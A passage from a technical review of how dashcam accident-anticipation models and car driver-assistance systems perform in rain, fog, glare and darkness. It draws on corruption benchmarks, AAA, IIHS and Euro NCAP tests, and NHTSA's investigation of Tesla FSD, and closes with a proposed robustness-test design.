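The test also includes little normal driving. The 888 clips last 2.2 hours in total, including the collisions, so rainy driving without an incident can amount to minutes at most. That is too little to measure how many false alarms per hour the models raise in rain.

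Hicsonmez and colleagues reviewed their own model's failures and found that these came mainly from poor visibility, such as in snow or strong sun from the front, but they give no counts. Their model had trained on far less footage than BADAS-2.0, so the two findings are compatible, but theirs is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from 25 snowy events.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Increasing the training set from 1,500 to 40,000 videos raised BADAS's AP on Nexar from 0.86 to 0.91, with the same network and training method. The training set doubled almost five times, so each doubling added about 0.01 on average. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that AP on validation clips rose with the logarithm of the number of training videos and hadn't levelled off at 40,000.

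Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, trained a different video network on a much smaller set of 316 Nexar videos. The results give a rough idea of the lower end of performance. The network's mean AP was 0.748, and its AUC was only 0.64 when the normal clips were limited to hard ones with a lot of movement.

BADAS-2.0 had one of the larger training sets, at 178,500 videos. On the Nexar challenge's own measure, AP rose from 0.925 for BADAS-1.0 to 0.940, and the false alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. The drop in false alarms matters more to a driver. It may have come more from which videos were chosen than from how many, because the new training set included normal clips that had triggered false alarms in BADAS-1.0. The network also gained a branch that predicts the scene one second ahead.

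More varied training data seems to help where the earlier data had a gap. BADAS-Open was trained only on collisions with cars and trucks, and its recall was noticeably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and lower still for animals. After animal crossings were deliberately added to the training data, BADAS-2.0 caught 78.9% of those events in advance, up from 66.1%. For collisions with infrastructure, the share rose from 68.8% to 90.6%. But it didn't improve for pedestrians or in rain, where it was already about 95%.

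Unlabelled video helped the smallest BADAS model even more. Trained from scratch on the labelled clips, it had an AP of 0.693 on the rare-situation test. Pretraining it to fill in hidden parts of 2.25 million ordinary dashcam videos raised its AP to 0.974. Ordinary footage is much easier to collect than crash footage, and it can include as much rain as needed.

All these gains are on Nexar's own footage, and the evidence from other cameras is harder to interpret. On DoTA, using 27 times as much data raised the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.72. BADAS-2.0 then scored 0.991 with about four times as much data again. Some of that jump is probably due to differences in scoring, because the BADAS-2.0 paper repeats the 2025 figures for the older models, although the outside retest had already given the public version 0.906 on the same accidents.

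The new scoring doesn't make the test easy for every model, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on crashes, scored 0.639 on DoTA in the same table. So BADAS-2.0 probably transfers well to dashcam footage collected by others. Goldshmidt and colleagues would need to score all three generations of BADAS with the same program to find out how much of that transfer comes from the extra data.

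## Tests in real bad weather, and whether simulated weather predicts them

Few tests of accident anticipation in natural bad weather report results by condition. BADAS-2.0 missed only about two of its roughly 76 events in rain, snow and fog, but an earlier BADAS model was used to help choose those events. Most of the other evidence is one comparison of warning times and two clips. Research on driving perception has produced much more evidence, including tests of the same models in simulated and real weather.

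### Anticipation results in natural weather

The slightly longer warnings that Guan and colleagues reported at night and on wet or icy roads come from CCD clips. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, sorted the clips by accident type, lighting and road surface, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They attribute the longer warnings to their own model's use of text. That model compares each frame with 573 reports of real accidents involving self-driving cars and 500 invented reports of safe driving, but only 28 of the accident reports list rain and two list fog or poor visibility.

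The model may simply score every wet road higher. Suppose its score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over the four seconds before a crash on a dry road. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the driver gets two seconds of warning. If a wet road adds 0.1 to every score, the alarm sounds 2.7 seconds before the crash, even though the model is no better at detecting the danger. The drawback appears only in normal driving, where a busy moment that scores 0.45 in the dry now scores 0.55 and sets off a false alarm. A model that detects the hazard earlier would give the same 2.7 seconds of warning without the false alarm, so tests that use only accident clips can't distinguish the two models.

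The mix of accidents could also explain the result. The model warned earliest of rear-end and head-on collisions and latest of collisions with pedestrians. If the wet or night-time clips contain a larger share of rear-end collisions, their average warning time would be longer even if rain and darkness had no effect.

The failure that Guan and colleagues show in poor light is just as ambiguous. Neither their model nor DSTA raised an alarm, but they count their model's much higher scores as an advantage. That is an advantage only if their model would have scored lower on an equally dark road with no accident ahead.

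The other single case is the rainy junction in DAD where the Predict and Resist model raised false alarms. Without a dry clip of the same junction, we can't tell whether the rain caused them.

### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark makes that missing comparison possible by artificially degrading clean images. Later benchmarks followed the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five severities each. The content of each photograph stays the same, so if a classifier recognises a dog in the clean copy but not in the foggy one, the fog is responsible. Testing at several severities shows whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at some point.

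Researchers can report a model's accuracy on corrupted images or the accuracy it loses relative to clean ones, and the two measures can rank models differently. In a 2026 test of video models, described below, a version of Qwen3.5 with two billion parameters scored 63.8% on corrupted video, 11.3 points lower than on clean video. A version with 0.8 billion parameters scored 56.0%, a drop of 10.4 points. The larger model is the better choice for a car because it is more accurate on corrupted video, even though it is slightly more sensitive to corruption.

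### Answers given without a picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about driving scenes and covers 15 corruptions, including fog, rain, water on the lens, a crashed camera and lost frames. They tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

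Most models' scores barely changed when the images were corrupted. People's accuracy on the same task dropped considerably, so the corruptions had removed relevant information. Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Clean images | No image |
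|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models did about as well without a picture. Each question names a camera and the position of the road user in its image, and models can often guess the movement from that. They can also score well by giving the most common answer. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the camera car's own behaviour, so they resampled the questions to reduce this bias.

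So a score that stays level under corruption can mean that the model copes with bad images or that it hardly uses images. People scored 93.3% on the clean images, which means those images contained plenty of evidence that the models didn't use.

A falling score is also hard to interpret, because a model can lose points by declining to answer. Given no picture, Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL did worse than guessing, possibly because they declined to choose an answer. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, many models lost accuracy, and some replied that they could not judge a road user's movement from such an image. GPT-4o lost 9 points in fog and 13 with a crashed camera. Declining to answer lowers a model's benchmark score, but a driver would rather be told that the system can't see than be given a confident guess. A typical anticipation model outputs only a probability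 of an accident, so it cannot report that it can't see.

### Losses in simulated weather

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included the two Qwen3.5 models in their test, *GRAPE-Bench*. They added 12 kinds of corruption to videos and asked three questions about each. The questions range from basic ones, such as whether the car stopped for a red light, to harder ones that involve counting or several events. For the four driving conditions, they used accident footage of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They applied the other eight corruptions to videos of daily life. Every degraded video has a clean version with the same questions.

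All 23 models that He and colleagues tested on these pairs lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy overall. This result differs sharply from DriveBench's, and the choice of questions is one likely reason. He and colleagues checked whether each question could be answered from general knowledge alone and revised those that could. The newer models and the use of video could also have contributed.

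| Corruption | Footage | Mean loss (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | driving | 9.5 | 6.4–11.9 |
| Rain | driving | 8.9 | 6.1–12.0 |
| Fog | driving | 8.7 | 5.0–12.6 |
| Night | driving | 6.4 | 4.5–9.4 |
| Partly obscured glass | daily life | 20.1 | 15.3–24.2 |
| Defocus | daily life | 14.1 | 10.8–19.4 |
| Low bitrate | daily life | 11.0 | 8.0–14.7 |
| Drops on the lens | daily life | 10.6 | 7.7–12.7 |
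| Underexposure | daily life | 9.6 | 6.5–14.8 |
| Motion blur | daily life | 7.1 | 4.5–9.9 |
| Overexposure | daily life | 5.7 | 4.3–7.0 |
| Bit errors | daily life | 4.4 | 2.9–6.4 |

Obscured glass caused the largest loss for each of the 23 models. He et al. simulated it with translucent patches that blur and tint what is behind them. In Ceccarelli and Secci's detection test, however, dirt on the lens barely changed the average score. The two tests used different overlays and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the newer result is a good reason not to dismiss dirt as a minor problem.

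The order of the rows is less reliable than it looks. Each corruption was applied at only one severity and to different videos, so thicker fog or easier clips could change the ranking. The daily-life rows also can't be compared directly with the driving rows.

Scores fell most on basic questions under 11 of the 12 corruptions. In simulated rain, models lost 12.2 points on basic questions and 7.0 on the hardest. This gap may partly reflect lower starting scores on the hard questions, which had less room to fall. The larger drop on basic questions still matters for safety, because two AI models rated them as more relevant to safe driving on average.

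### Real weather, with more than a camera

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings instead of simulation. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 test frames from K-Radar, a dataset recorded in rain, sleet, snow and fog as well as normal weather. The models received the camera image and two overhead views drawn from lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar.

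Yan and colleagues divided the questions about decisions into three kinds, and the models did far better on one kind than on the other two.

| Model | Choose a safe fallback | Identify the risk | Judge a planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 99.8% | 60.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 94.7% | 55.1% | 52.2% |

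The models nearly always chose a cautious action when visibility was poor, but they often couldn't tell where the danger was. A model that simply preferred the most cautious option would presumably also do well on the fallback questions. Guan and colleagues' warning times have the same ambiguity. A collision warning has to respond to a particular road user, so general caution in bad weather, though sensible, isn't enough.

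Yan and colleagues also conclude that bad weather consistently lowers performance, but their figures don't support this. They asked models how well each sensor could see a given object. GPT-5 was right 39.6% of the time in normal weather, 37.8% in fog, 48.2% in snow and 53.6% in sleet. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. Two other models have identical scores in all five conditions, to two decimal places, although their results by sensor are very different, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

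Gemini may also have scored high partly because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels and questions before people checked them.

Adding lidar and radar helped only a little. Qwen2.5-VL's average score on spatial questions rose from 44.4% to 48.9%, and two driving models gained less than two points. These models were trained mainly on ordinary images, so the gains may be small because they interpret overhead views poorly rather than because the sensors detected little.

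### Whether simulated and real weather agree

GRAPE-Bench allows the most direct comparison, because He and colleagues ran the same 23 models on 572 videos of real driving, most of them in rain, snow or fog or at night. The models ranked in a fairly similar order on the simulated and real videos. The rank correlation between their average scores in the four simulated driving conditions and their scores on the real videos is 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order.

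That figure is high largely because the models range from 0.8 billion to 125 billion parameters. On almost any test, the largest would rank near the top and the smallest near the bottom. Choosing between two particular models is riskier, because 39 of the 253 possible pairs (about 15%) swap order. For example, Cosmos-Reason2 (8B) rises from 13th to 7th, and InternVL3.5 (14B) falls from 12th to 18th.

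Some of these reversals are large and consistent. The table compares the results of Gemma 4 (31B) and Cosmos-Reason2 (32B), averaged over the three questions for each video.

| Condition | Simulated: Gemma | Simulated: Cosmos | Real: Gemma | Real: Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Snow | 68.8% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Night | 74.7% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
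| Fog | 73.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 87.3% |

Anyone who chose between them on the simulated results would pick the weaker model for real weather in all four conditions. The simulation can't be the whole reason for this mismatch, because adding back each model's measured loss shows that Gemma also led on the clean twins, by about two to four points. Some of its advantage therefore came from the scenes and questions, which are different in the real set. He and colleagues likewise attribute the reversal to a broader distribution shift and not to the weather effects alone.

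The drop in scores caused by real bad weather can't be compared with the drop caused by simulated weather, because the real videos have no matching clear-weather versions. Both models scored higher in real fog than in simulated fog, but the questions about the real videos may have been easier. An exact match is impossible because traffic never repeats exactly, but repeated drives along the same road in clear and foggy weather would at least remove the differences in scenery and camera.

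ObsDriveBench provides a smaller example of the same problem. Yan and colleagues trained ObsDrive, starting from Qwen2.5-VL (7B), and tested both models on other datasets. ObsDrive scored higher in every simulated condition they took from DriveBench, including rain, where it scored 41.5% on perception questions and Qwen2.5-VL scored 40.1%. In real rain, using only the camera, ObsDrive scored lower, with 54.3% to Qwen2.5-VL's 55.9%. These gaps are small and the questions differ, so this result alone is weak evidence that a small lead in simulated rain does not carry over to real rain.

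Simulated weather does seem useful for training. He et al. trained Qwen3.5 (9B) on their degraded videos, and its accuracy on videos of real bad weather rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. The gain was 5.5 points in rain and 2.8 in fog. Some of it may have come from practice with the style of question. Training the model on the clean versions of the same videos would test this.

The same experiment also gave the clearest evidence that a score on simulated weather can mislead. He and colleagues trained the model for two passes at different learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the network. One version scored 87.3% on simulated videos it hadn't trained on, and another scored 87.4%. On the real videos, they scored 81.8% and 75.0% respectively. The second version had fitted the simulated effects so closely that it did worse in real weather than before training.

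### How small the real test sets are

Researchers have used simulated fog for longer in object detection, but they have few real photographs to check it against. According to Taylor and colleagues, the Foggy Driving set has 101 images, of which only 33 have fine annotations. Training a detector on simulated fog raised its average precision for cars on those 33 images from 30.5 to 35.3. The improvement is plausible, but a few crowded streets could account for much of it.

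DAWN is larger, with 1,027 images, but they are spread over four kinds of weather. It also has no official split between training and test images, so two teams reporting DAWN scores may have tested on different images.

Even the real half of GRAPE-Bench has only 100 videos in fog, with three questions about each. If the 300 questions were independent, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about four points either way. The true margin is wider because questions about the same video aren't independent. The sample is large enough to detect the reversal between Gemma and Cosmos, which appears in all four conditions, but not to rank models that are a point or two apart.

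### What carries over to accident anticipation

The number of warnings an anticipation model loses in fog depends on which vehicles the detector misses, not just how many. If fog halves the number of vehicles a detector finds within 100 metres, we can't calculate the loss of warnings from that figure alone.

| What the detector loses | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|
| every vehicle more than 50 m away | at a closing speed of 25 m/s, it can come no earlier than 2 s before the collision |
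| every vehicle in every second frame | it comes 0.35 s late in the memory example given earlier |
| all motorcycles, on a road where they make up half the traffic | it never comes for a collision with a motorcycle |

All three could give the same detection score. Missing distant vehicles might matter little in a city, where many hazards appear at close range, but a great deal on a fast road. Missing every motorcycle would severely harm anticipation on DAD, where more than half of the accidents involve motorcycles.

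Question answering is even further from anticipation. In the simulated half of GRAPE-Bench, the models saw the whole clip before they answered, so fog that hid a hazard for an extra second might not affect the score at all. Only 33 of the 1,716 questions about real videos require a prediction. The models are different too. VLALERT builds on a vision-language model, but DSTA and BADAS don't, and there is no reason to expect them to lose the same number of points.

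The lesson about missing images applies more directly, though the test needs a change. An anticipation model receives no written question that it could answer by guessing, so if every clip were black and equally long, its average precision would fall to the base rate. The cues it might exploit are in the picture, such as the difference in quality between CCD's two sources. A better control would cover all the road users and leave the rest of the scene visible. If average precision hardly fell, the model couldn't have been relying much on the traffic, and its stability in rain would mean very little.

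He and colleagues' videos could also support a direct test, because they show real accidents in both a clear version and one with simulated degradation. Researchers could cut both versions just before the collision, run an anticipation model on them and measure how much later the alarm sounds in the degraded one. The result would probably be too optimistic for fog, because He and colleagues simulate it with drifting patches of haze and do not describe the haze as increasing with distance.

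## What deployed driving systems show in rain, fog and glare

When a car's camera can't see, the consequences depend on what the car uses it for. A warning system only sounds an alarm, so when it misses a hazard the driver is no worse off than in a car without one, unless they have come to rely on it. Needless hard braking is dangerous, so carmakers generally set automatic emergency braking to act only just before a crash and on strong evidence. Driving software such as Tesla's steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while the driver supervises. If it stops detecting the car ahead, it can keep driving towards that car.

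A dashcam accident anticipation model would be a warning system, but the tests and investigations of poor visibility mainly cover braking and driving software.

### Braking with water on the windscreen

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four common SUVs towards a stopped car to test their automatic braking. In ideal conditions none of them hit it, according to MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech*. In simulated rain, they hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h), according to AAA's *Rained Out*. Lane-keeping systems, which steer a drifting car back, let it leave its lane in 69% of runs. AAA also tested the cars with insects and dirt on the windscreen, but rain had the biggest effect.

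All four cars had radar in the bumper and a camera behind the windscreen. HowStuffWorks' *Car Safety Systems Don't Always 'See' in Bad Weather, AAA Says* explains that rain hardly affects radar, so the engineers needed to wet only the glass in front of the camera. They simulated rain by spraying the windscreen with a pump and nozzle, according to the car site CarPro.

This set-up reproduces water on the windscreen, the part of rain that degrades the image most, but not the haze between cars, the spray from traffic or the reflections on a wet road. The road presumably stayed fairly dry, so the collisions probably came from late or missed detection rather than poor grip.

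The radar could still detect the stopped car, but a third of the faster runs ended in a collision. The systems most likely required the camera to confirm the radar's detection before they braked hard, because radar also picks up echoes from signs, bridges and parked cars, and a system that braked for all of them would be unusable. A second sensor therefore adds less protection if both have to agree.

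Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 17.5 metres from 35 mph. If its detector first finds a stopped car 12 metres ahead, it can brake in time from 25 mph but not from 35 mph.

These figures are out of date, since the cars are at least five years old. They also pool four models, which can hide large differences between them.

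### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, paid for a study that reports results for each car. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting, the headlights, the dummy's clothing and the side from which it crossed, with up to three trials in each of 26 combinations.

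| Car | Trials | Ended in a collision | Average reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

Overall, 59% of the 167 trials ended in a collision, but this average isn't representative of any of the three cars. Collision rates also don't account for impact speed, and a slower impact is much less likely to kill. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but slowed down nearly twice as much.

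The two cars that did badly had radar as well as a camera. Subaru's system did better with a pair of forward cameras and no forward radar, so darkness alone doesn't make the task impossible for cameras.

More light helped the cars slow down, but unevenly. With dipped headlights, no street lighting and a dummy dressed in black, the Honda didn't slow at all and the Mazda cut its speed by 30%. Full beam raised the reduction to 40% for the Honda and 68% for the Mazda. Street lighting of 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends at crossings, raised the Mazda's reduction to 84%.

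When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any trial, however bright the street lighting. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected a set of bright segments instead of a human shape. The strips add light to the image, so missing information seems an unlikely cause. The failure looks more like the other problem that fog causes for detectors, which is that the image is unlike those in the training set. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, but on fluorescent material, which might change the result.

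The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier standard night test, according to AutoInformed. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the rating was a poor guide to how the car performed when the clothing changed.

The test used one car of each model, and the researchers stopped testing a combination after two clear successes or failures in a row, so its percentages are not estimates of collision rates on real roads. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study by Cicchino of police-reported crashes, which found that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but brought no benefit on unlit roads at night. Crash statistics reflect everyday driving, but researchers can't tell from them whether the camera missed the pedestrian or the car braked too late.

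### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, designed part of its 2026 crash avoidance protocol to reward systems that keep working when the test changes. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain this scheme in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*.

The standard part of the test covers a grid of speeds and impact positions. The carmaker predicts how its car will perform in each cell, and testers check a random selection of cells. Further tests, called robustness layers, then vary one factor at a time.

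| Layer | What changes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target's appearance | type, colour or shape of the other road user | driving on public roads |
| Weather and dirt | rain, fog, dirt, ice, humidity | driving on public roads |
| Lighting and clutter | darkness, sun or headlight glare, signs, bystanders | test track for darkness and clutter, public roads for glare |
| Driver's behaviour | normal human steering and pedal use instead of a robot | test track |
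| Target's behaviour | small changes in speed, acceleration, starting position or direction | test track |

The last column is split because testers can switch off a track's lights but can't produce fog on demand. The evidence for the conditions at issue here is therefore less controlled. On a public road, fog density and traffic behaviour vary together, and a test driver may wait weeks for the right fog or the right traffic.

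Perez and colleagues measured how much the layers that can be tested on a track affect the sensors. They were from the Spanish testing company Applus+ IDIADA and from Euro NCAP, so they were partly assessing their own scheme. They fitted a saloon with a production camera behind the windscreen and a production long-range radar in the grille, and used satellite positioning accurate to two centimetres to establish the target's true location. For each ten-metre band of distance, they calculated how often each sensor reported the target and how far off the reported position and speed were.

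The radar was hardly affected by any layer. The camera performed much worse at night, detecting the target less often and estimating its distance and closing speed less accurately. Errors in distance and speed can delay a warning even when the camera detects the car. If a car is 30 metres ahead and closing at 15 metres a second, the collision is two seconds away. A camera that measures 36 metres and 12 metres a second puts the collision three seconds away, so a program set to warn at two seconds will warn late.

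Changing the target's direction of travel also affected the camera, although Euro NCAP intended this layer to test the car's decisions rather than its perception. The camera detected a turned target less often beyond 100 metres and misjudged its distance when it was nearer. Neither sensor detected crossing cars early enough for the test to measure any effects, because neither was designed to look that far to the side. A single forward-facing dashcam may also detect crossing cars too late, depending on its field of view.

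Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting their control software, without buying better sensors. That conclusion is a little optimistic, given how the camera performed at night. It also doesn't cover rain, fog, dirt or glare, which they did not test but expect to have a significant effect, based on earlier research.

### Dirty and damaged sensors

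Radar has done well in the dark, but not in every condition. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied lasting damage and build-up on cameras, radar and lidar for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*. They imitated wear with samples such as sandblasted acrylic for the optical sensors and panels with body filler for the radar, each at three levels of severity. Road grime and badly done repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned.

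The researchers then tested a complete vehicle with degraded sensors. A feature switched off, kept working but performed worse, or showed no change, depending on the fault and on how the software combined the sensor data.

A driving feature that keeps running when its performance drops is more dangerous than one that switches itself off, because the driver gets no signal to take over. A safe system therefore needs to detect when its view has deteriorated, and NHTSA has been investigating this function in Tesla's cars.

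### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car on ordinary roads, but the driver has to stay ready to take over, so NHTSA classes it as driver assistance. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

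| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | a Tesla with FSD engaged is in a fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts to develop an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after four crashes, covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles |
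| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answers are due |

The nine crashes happened in glare, fog and airborne dust, and caused one death and one injury. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person who died was a pedestrian. Ordinary rain and darkness are mostly outside the investigation, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear for itself, and it notes that wipers and headlights may deal with those two.

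NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the agency's findings at the close of the first stage. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

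An alert one second before impact is of little use. At 90 km/h, the car is then 25 metres from the obstacle and needs about 45 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes instantly.

Tesla began an update to its detection system the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is now examining both the original system and the updated one, along with six more recent incidents. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

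In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. Such a method could recover detail around the sun that the sensor recorded but ordinary processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from saturated pixels or reveal a car hidden in dust. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the tests behind Tesla's claim and asks which cars and software versions have the feature.

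The outcome also depends heavily on the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the same letter, NHTSA asks why, and whether anyone studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It also asks Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to take over in fog.

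Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of these crashes, and cars with radar also hit things in the AAA and IIHS tests.

An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but by early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the case. A Sina Finance article of 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), by 试驾备忘录, describes the investigation as still under way, though the article is AI-generated and carries little weight by itself. It also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. That would help when the software detects fog, but NHTSA is concerned about cases where it doesn't.

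### How much nine crashes can prove

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because that requires knowing how many miles drivers used FSD in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes would mean one per million miles if they had used it for 9 million miles in those conditions, but one per 100 million if they had used it for 900 million. The count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

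NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures would make it possible to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its rate in fog, because NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by weather. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate for people driving themselves in the same fog, since people crash more in fog too.

The finding about late alerts comes only from crashes, so it can't be used to estimate how often detection fails. When the software detects poor visibility early and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate. A detection system that worked 99 times out of 100 could still have failed in every crash on NHTSA's list. The nine cases do establish that the system fails in conditions drivers commonly meet, and they show how it fails.

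In its July letter, NHTSA asks for figures that could settle this. They include the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of Tesla's detection software, the amount of fog, glare and dust in its training and test data, and the score at which it raises an alert. NHTSA also asks how far away the cameras can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

Tesla's changes to reduce needless braking in poor visibility may also have led to more missed hazards. Setting an anticipation model's alarm threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

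### Dashcams

Carmakers fitted all these systems. A dashcam is at some disadvantage because it usually has no radar, and a driver may stick it to a part of the windscreen that the wipers don't reach. But it can't brake, so a false alarm from a dashcam does less harm than one from an emergency braking system.

None of the AAA, IIHS or Euro NCAP work described here tested a dashcam's collision warnings, and much of the evidence on those warnings comes from companies with a commercial interest. Nexar's tests of BADAS and the outside retest, done partly by Verizon Connect, both used recorded clips. Such tests can show whether an alarm would have sounded before a crash in the rain, but not whether a driver would have trusted it after repeated false alarms in wet weather.

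## What a robustness test should measure

A driver could not learn from any of the anticipation tests described so far how many more warnings a dashcam misses in fog, or how many more false ones it gives in rain. A test that measured both would need the steps below, roughly in this order.

### State the conditions first

The makers first write down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. These might be daylight or lit roads, closing speeds up to 90 km/h, visibility above 150 metres, up to 10 mm of rain an hour, and a camera behind the wiped part of the windscreen. Without this list, the makers can blame any failure afterwards on weather the system was never meant to handle.

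The list also has to be physically possible. At a closing speed of 25 metres a second, a warning 1.5 seconds before impact requires detecting the other vehicle from 37.5 metres away. If a detector needs 20% of an object's clear-air contrast, as assumed earlier, visibility must be at least about 70 metres, and no maker can promise the warning in thicker fog.

The test should still include worse conditions, but to pass in them, the system must detect that it can't work and alert the driver.

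*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) can serve as a checklist of faults to include in the test. It sorts camera, radar and lidar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Combinations are easy to forget, but a cold morning can bring condensation, a low sun and a dirty windscreen at once.

### Degrade the raw video

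Testers then take clear accident clips and clear normal drives and add each corruption to the full-resolution video, before the model processes it. Adding the corruption to stored features would not test how the detector handles it, as the noise experiments showed. Resizing also changes how strong the noise is. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes the newest BADAS model, which shrinks every frame to 256 by 256 pixels. For a video of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each pixel the model receives covers about 14 of the original ones, and averaging over 14 pixels cuts independent noise by a factor of nearly four. Noise added after the resize would therefore be almost four times as strong as the same noise on the sensor.

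A robustness test should apply corruptions in the order they would affect real footage. For a dashcam, this means adding fog first, then drops on the glass, then blur and sensor noise, and compressing the video last. Compressing first would preserve faint detail that a real camera would discard. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, a test of programs that count people in photographs of crowds, group most of their 23 corruptions by where they arise: in the scene, in the lens, on the sensor, or in encoding and transmission. They apply the corruptions one at a time and list combinations such as low light with blur and compression as untested.

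A simulated corruption also has to persist across frames as the real one does. A raindrop should stay in place until the wiper passes, and fog density should stay constant throughout a clip. Drawing new random values for each frame turns the test into another noise test.

Simulating fog requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which a dashcam doesn't record. A depth-estimation network can estimate it, with errors. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 54 metres away keeps 20% of its contrast. If the network overestimates the distance by 20%, the simulated car keeps only 14%. Depth estimates that jump between frames would also make the fog flicker, so testers should smooth them over time and watch the foggy video before using it.

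### Match the severity to real weather

A label such as "severity 3" has no meaning until someone has compared it with real weather. To do this for rain and snow, Hasan and Peng compared crowd photographs labelled as rainy or snowy with clear ones and looked for simple image statistics that distinguished them. They kept contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then set the strength of the simulated weather so that each of their three levels fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on these statistics.

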